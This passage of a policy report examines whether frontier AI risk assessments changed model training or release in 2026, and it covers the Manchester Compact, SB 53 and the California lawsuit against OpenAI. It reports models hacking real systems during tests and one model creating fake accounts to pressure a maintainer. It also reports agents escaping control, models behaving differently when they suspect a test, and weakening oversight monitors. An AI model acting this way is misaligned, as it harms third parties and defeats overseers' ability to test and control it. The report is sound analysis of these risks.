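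Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants governments to agree on principles first. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a Manchester Compact in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

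An international agreement, unlike any state law, could reassure each country that its developers won't fall behind if they stop to fix a problem. It could also set a common format for assessments, so that a company doesn't write a different one for each government.

The record suggests that the compact's effect will depend largely on what it leaves to its signatories. Section 208 was binding law that set a deadline, listed required contents and put an office in charge, and agencies still skipped PIAs or finished them late. A compact that calls for "independent checks" without naming a checker, a date or a consequence would be easier to satisfy on paper. Governments could make it more useful by agreeing on one narrow duty, such as an outside review before a developer uses a much stronger model internally, and reporting each year which companies had complied.

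Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Until one passes, Britain will be asking other countries to accept principles it hasn't yet written into its own frontier AI law.

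## Whether frontier risk assessments have changed training or release

Developers assessed their models before any of these laws took effect, so there is already a record to examine. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted a model after finding that it was very good at hacking. Both decisions are better documented than any design change credited to a privacy impact assessment (PIA). But the restrictions came late in development, and accidents that the assessments had not predicted revealed some of the year's most alarming model behavior.

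The table covers six decisions. Many of the findings come from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and safety tests.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Very strong hacking ability | No general release |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Hacking ability that could cause serious damage if misused | General release with filters; a small group got a version with fewer |
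| August | "Model 2" (Anthropic) | Somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 | No plan to release it; heavy use inside the company |
| August–September | Astra (OpenAI) | "Critical" cybersecurity risk | Slower release; strongest hacking abilities limited to trusted testers at first |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Risk of catastrophe from misaligned behavior raised from "very low" to "low" | Released, with filters |
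| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Risk still "low"; disputed finding on AI research | Released, with filters |

### Models that developers held back

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, reported a large jump in benchmark scores. The company did not release the model to the public, largely because of its hacking ability, and instead shared it with a limited group of partners. Nine weeks later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a successor in two forms. Fable 5 was open to everyone but passed questions on some topics, such as cybersecurity, to a less capable model. Mythos 5 was the same model without some of those safeguards, and went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

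There is a good case that Anthropic's assessment led to these restrictions, because the finding came before the decision and the filters target the danger it identified. Anthropic set the filters strictly enough that they sometimes block harmless requests. They trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions, but that is still a lot for a popular product.

It is less clear that the formal assessment made the difference. Anyone at Anthropic who had worked with the model for a week probably knew how well it could hack, so the company might have held it back without writing a system card. Testing may have mattered more in deciding how strict the filters had to be. (The Commerce Department's forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models, three days after the June launch, was the government's decision and reveals nothing about the company's own assessment.)

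In the clearest example of a delay, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1 the company announced that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Only trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities at first.

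OpenAI therefore slowed down when it suspected a danger and announced a broad release after confirming one. This makes sense if OpenAI used the time to work out how to restrict the dangerous abilities, but it would be odd if the rating alone had driven the decision.

OpenAI faced other strong pressures that summer. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons both to look careful and to keep launching products. The assessment probably determined which abilities OpenAI restricted, but its effect on the delay is harder to separate from that of the attack.

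A company that delays a release at least gives something up, so a delay is better evidence than a company's statement that an assessment "informed" its thinking. In March 2026, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* described how rivalry pushes companies away from such caution, and a competitor is likely to step in when one company refuses something on safety grounds.

Not every unreleased model is a success for risk assessment. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had no plans to release Model 2, but no assessment seems to have been responsible. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026).

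Apart from the delay to Astra, the changes in these cases were filters and limits on who could use a model. In the simple model, such measures have a low C even on launch day, while retraining a finished model has a very high C. They can still prevent a lot of harm. A filter that stops an amateur from getting help with an attack matters more than a rule that a government database must delete records sooner. But the model keeps the dangerous ability, and someone may still reach it by getting around the filter or stealing the weights.

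### Concerns that did not stop a release

On September 1, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". Recent incidents had made the company less certain, but it still released the models.

This is defensible, since a low risk may be worth taking and Anthropic disclosed the change. The card also links a finding to a safeguard unusually directly. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its filters and accepted that they would keep blocking some harmless requests. But it relaxed one rule, allowing all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

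The November release was more contentious. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing an estimate published days earlier by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

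METR's separate tests of the model give Anthropic some support. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The two findings are compatible, because a tool can nearly double the speed of research without being able to do all of it. Which finding matters depends on the threshold, which Anthropic sets itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed updated thresholds for both AI research and biological and chemical weapons. SB 53 allows developers to move their thresholds, which makes those thresholds weak limits.

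Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the next threshold for biological weapons, but complained that it was unclear what result would have crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. If nobody has said whether 20 or 50 days would be too many, the estimate can rise with each release without anyone having to make a decision.

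The timing was better than in most PIAs. METR's observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before the November 9 release, so Anthropic had time to act on them. METR was unpaid and approved the final text, although Anthropic could review and edit its draft. In September, METR had only limited access, and it learned much more about the company's research in October.

### Accidents that the assessments missed

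On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four such incidents. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August, months after releasing that model. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

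In its assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking puzzle that the model can't solve without breaking the rules. It has also renewed its efforts to fix or remove training exercises that reward bad behavior. The incidents prompted this change in training, after the earlier assessments had missed the problem.

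A similar incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI (2026) reported that in July, a month after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

These incidents also show that testing a model can itself cause harm, a risk that privacy assessments don't carry. The benefits office can't leak its database by filling in a PIA, but testers of hacking ability have to let a model hack, often with its safeguards off. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some evaluations in the summer while they added monitoring and other protections, according to Fortune (2026). A legal duty to test more or earlier could therefore cause harm unless developers can contain the models they test.

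### What the laws can take credit for

Anthropic tests its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, ties safeguards to a model's abilities, and is older than any of the state laws. It now also has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. The September system card reports one set of tests for both documents, so we can't tell from it which tests or safeguards resulted from the law.

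The best comparison is with what developers did before SB 53. In May 2025, months before California passed the law, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The 2026 restrictions follow the same pattern and would probably have happened without the law.

California has acted against a developer, though at least partly under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also said the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI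 For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026).

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that:

- hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later
- OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards while testing experimental models, after assuring the public that it tested them under strict control
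- OpenAI broke its own internal policies
- OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing

No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other laws, so the case could still involve SB 53.

Bonta has clear reasons to want the older laws. SB 53 treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified. The fines under SB 53 are also small for a large company. Under the nuisance claim, Bonta is asking for a court order to end the danger, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. That would affect the company's practice much more than a fine for a late report.

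The suit also gives prosecutors a way to use published safety policies without relying on SB 53. If a company tells the public that it tests models in secure conditions but doesn't, a prosecutor can use the statement as evidence of deception. But the suit, like SB 53, gives other companies a reason to promise less.

The European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to judge whether they will change what companies train. Developers may also have changed their plans in anticipation, which would be as hard to detect as an engineer dropping a bad idea before anyone writes the privacy impact assessment.

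### When a model recognizes the test

A passport chip responds the same way to a government tester and a thief, but an AI model may behave better when it detects that a scenario looks artificial. The closest familiar example is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, whereas a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

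In 96 percent of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings AISI published on December 2. Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic had found the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, and had said this made the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

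Suppose, as an invented example, that a model breaks the rules in 1 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 10 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, testers will measure a violation rate of 1.36 percent (0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10). If it suspects a test in only 5 percent of real cases, the rate in real use will be 9.55 percent (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 10), about seven times the measured rate. Testers could look only at the runs where the model doesn't suspect a test, but a thousand runs would include only about 40 of these, with about four violations.

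The 96 percent figure doesn't establish that anything like this is happening, because a model can consider whether it is in a test, decide that it doesn't matter and behave as usual. For a more relevant measure, Anthropic's researchers use tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. They found that it did in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Without the direction and size of the effect, a reader can't correct the safety results for it.

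Believing they are in a test could also make models more reckless. This may have happened in the summer's incidents, when Anthropic's models attacked real systems after being told they were in a simulation. AISI checked something similar by replaying its own incident. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, which counts against belief in a test as the explanation in that case. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the result doesn't show whether they are better behaved or better at recognizing a test.

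In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They separately examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. Reporting both results gives readers some idea of how far to trust the sabotage findings.

With cars, the solution was to measure emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor what a model does in real use, usually by having another AI model check its actions and written reasoning. AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. A regulator who asks only for pre-release test results will therefore learn less as models improve, and monitoring will make up for only part of the loss.

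### Strong models that stay inside the company

An assessment at release also does not cover the period when only the developer can use a new model. The attack on Hugging Face came from experimental models that OpenAI had not released, so even a perfect review at release would have come too late to prevent it. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data.

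Anthropic's analysis suggests that this period deserves more attention than the release. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that its own use of its models was more likely than customers' use to lead to catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knew about. That is plausible, because a model inside the company can work on the code, security and training of its successors. The report also covers a review that Anthropic conducts before internal deployment, which is the right time for one, though the company is reviewing itself.

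Doubts among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI became public in late November. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said the companies had struggled to contain or control these models in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

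The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how widely their views are shared among the staff of two large companies. But they know the models, and much of what they described fits public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician had recently used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the internal models are clearly ahead of the public ones. Anthropic and AISI have both said publicly that testing and monitoring are getting harder.

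OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Mills found that both companies were discussing whether to keep their most powerful models internal and sell only products built with them. Anthropic's point is a good answer to this idea. Keeping the models internal would keep them away from criminals, but SB 53 would then require only confidential summaries of their risks, and the public would know least about the strongest models.

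Anthropic's spokesperson also said the company had delayed pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. Of the changes either company has described, this one came at the point when changes are easiest to make. Anthropic did not tell Axios which model it was or whether a risk assessment had prompted the delay.
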